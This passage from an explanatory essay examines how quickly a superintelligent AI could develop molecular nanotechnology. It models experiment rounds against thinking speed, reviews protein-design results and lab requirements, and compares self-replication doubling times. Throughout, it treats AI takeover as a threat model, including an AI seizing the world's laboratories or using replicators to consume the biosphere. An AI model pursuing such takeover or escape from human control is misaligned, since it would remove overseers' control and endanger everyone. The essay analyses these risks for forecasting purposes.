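One of their examples is Einstein's general theory of relativity. Astronomers tested its prediction about starlight during an eclipse in 1919, but careful thinkers could already tell that the theory was right because it explained the orbit of Mercury. Einstein's correction of an earlier error also supports them. His first prediction of how much the sun bends starlight, in 1911, was only half the correct figure, and he corrected it in 1915 by finishing the theory, without waiting for an eclipse. However, relativity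 follows from a few simple principles, whereas a silicon surface has defects and stray molecules that differ from sample to sample.

A simple calculation shows what matters most. Suppose a project needs N rounds of experiments, one after another. Each round takes L days in the laboratory and H days of human thinking, and the AI thinks s times as fast as people. The total time is:

T = N × (L + H/s)

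If a project took 200 rounds, each with 2 days in the laboratory and 12 days of thinking, people would need 2,800 days, or almost eight years. An AI that thought 10,000 times as fast would need about 13 months, nearly all of it spent waiting for laboratory work. Thinking even faster would save almost no time, but if better judgement cut the number of rounds to 20, the AI would need only about 40 days. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows how many rounds a nanofactory would take. Yudkowsky and Soares in effect assume a few, while the founder assumes a great many.

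Protein design provides some evidence. In June 2025 the start-up Chai Discovery reported that its AI had designed antibodies, proteins that attach to a particular target, for 52 different targets. The company tested no more than 20 designs for each target, and about 16% of the designs worked, more than a hundred times the rate of earlier computer methods. Better design had replaced much of the trial and error, but the laboratory work still took up to two weeks, and half the targets had no working design after the first round.

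Drexler also expected nanotechnology to begin with proteins. In *AI has unblocked progress toward generative nanotechnologies*, he says that protein design was disappointing for 40 years until AI removed the obstacle. Researchers led by David Baker at the University of Washington reported in February 2025 that they had used AI to design new enzymes for a reaction with several steps. Drexler still calls the remaining chain of developments "long", with several generations of materials and devices between designed proteins and a nanofactory. He expects AI to set the pace because he thinks design will be the slowest part.

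That is easier to believe for the moving parts than for the chemistry. The founder agreed that AI could greatly speed up the design of gears and arms, as long as they are large, stiff and slow enough that their movements don't break bonds. Simple simulations can model such parts. Forming the bonds is harder, and the results of 2025 and 2026 came from people working at microscopes.

An AI would also need a laboratory. titotal pointed out that a laboratory run by people would work at human speed, and that somebody would have to build a robotic one first. One reader replied that people could do the physical work for the AI, and that a specialized automated laboratory might take a year or two to build if a whole country was willing to help. Today's remote laboratories mostly handle liquids in small wells, which might help with the protein stage but not with placing atoms.

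For a takeover, when an AI could build a nanofactory matters as much as whether it could. Human failure to build one is arguably weak evidence of what a superintelligence could do. Someone in 1600 might have wrongly called flying machines impossible because no engineer could build one. But as titotal answered, that person would have been right to say that they were at least a century away. An AI that could build a nanofactory only after it controlled the world's laboratories would already have taken over by other means.

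Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* proposes making such arguments more precise by choosing a specific technology, stating how capable the AI is and what equipment it has, and then estimating how long development would take. For a nanofactory, the estimate would depend heavily on how many rounds of experiments were needed, and the recent work on silicon is one of the few places to start looking for that number.

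### How fast small machines could multiply

Once a self-copying machine existed, growth could be very fast. Forethought treats nanotechnology as the last of three stages of industrial growth, after AI-directed workers and robot factories, and estimates its maximum growth rate from how fast living things reproduce. Some bacteria double in hours, but Forethought doubts that anything so simple could build a whole economy, so it also considers animals with brains. Fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks. Based on these examples, Forethought suggests days or weeks as the fastest plausible doubling time.

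| What multiplies | Doubling time | Time to grow a thousandfold |
|---|---|---|
| Drexler's proposed molecular factories | 1 hour | 10 hours |
| Fastest recently developed algae | Just over 2 hours | Under a day |
| Many ordinary algae | 10–20 hours | 4–8 days |
| Fruit flies | Days | Weeks |
| Rats | About 6 weeks | 14 months |
| Automated factories, by several estimates | About 1 year | 10 years |

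The doubling times in the first three rows of the table come from Yudkowsky and Soares. Nanotechnology would matter so much if it worked because Drexler's machines would grow as much in ten hours as ordinary automated industry might in ten years.

Algae are a fairer comparison than animals, since they make themselves from light, water, carbon dioxide and a few minerals. A fruit fly eats fruit and yeast that other organisms have already grown, so its doubling time leaves out most of the work of turning raw materials into a fly. It resembles a robot that assembles copies of itself from bought parts, and it can't make anything else. Having a brain doesn't make an animal a better comparison, because the brain doesn't help it build machines, and a molecular factory could take its instructions from a computer elsewhere.

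A bacterium that doubled every 20 minutes would outweigh the Earth in less than two days if nothing stopped it, but it soon runs out of food. Algae also keep up their fastest growth only while they have plenty of light and food. Once algae in a pond begin to shade one another, their growth depends on the pond's area. A good pond yields about 20 grams of dry algae per square metre a day, or about 20 tonnes per square kilometre a day. Machines that captured sunlight as well as solar panels do could produce several times more, but their output would still be limited by the area they covered.

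Freitas calculated that microscopic machines living on sunlight and air could consume the whole biosphere in under three days. Yudkowsky and Soares say the calculation mixes cautious and generous assumptions, and that the physical limit on how quickly this could happen might be anywhere from three hours to thirty days. These figures assume a working machine already exists, so they exclude the time an AI would need to build the first one.
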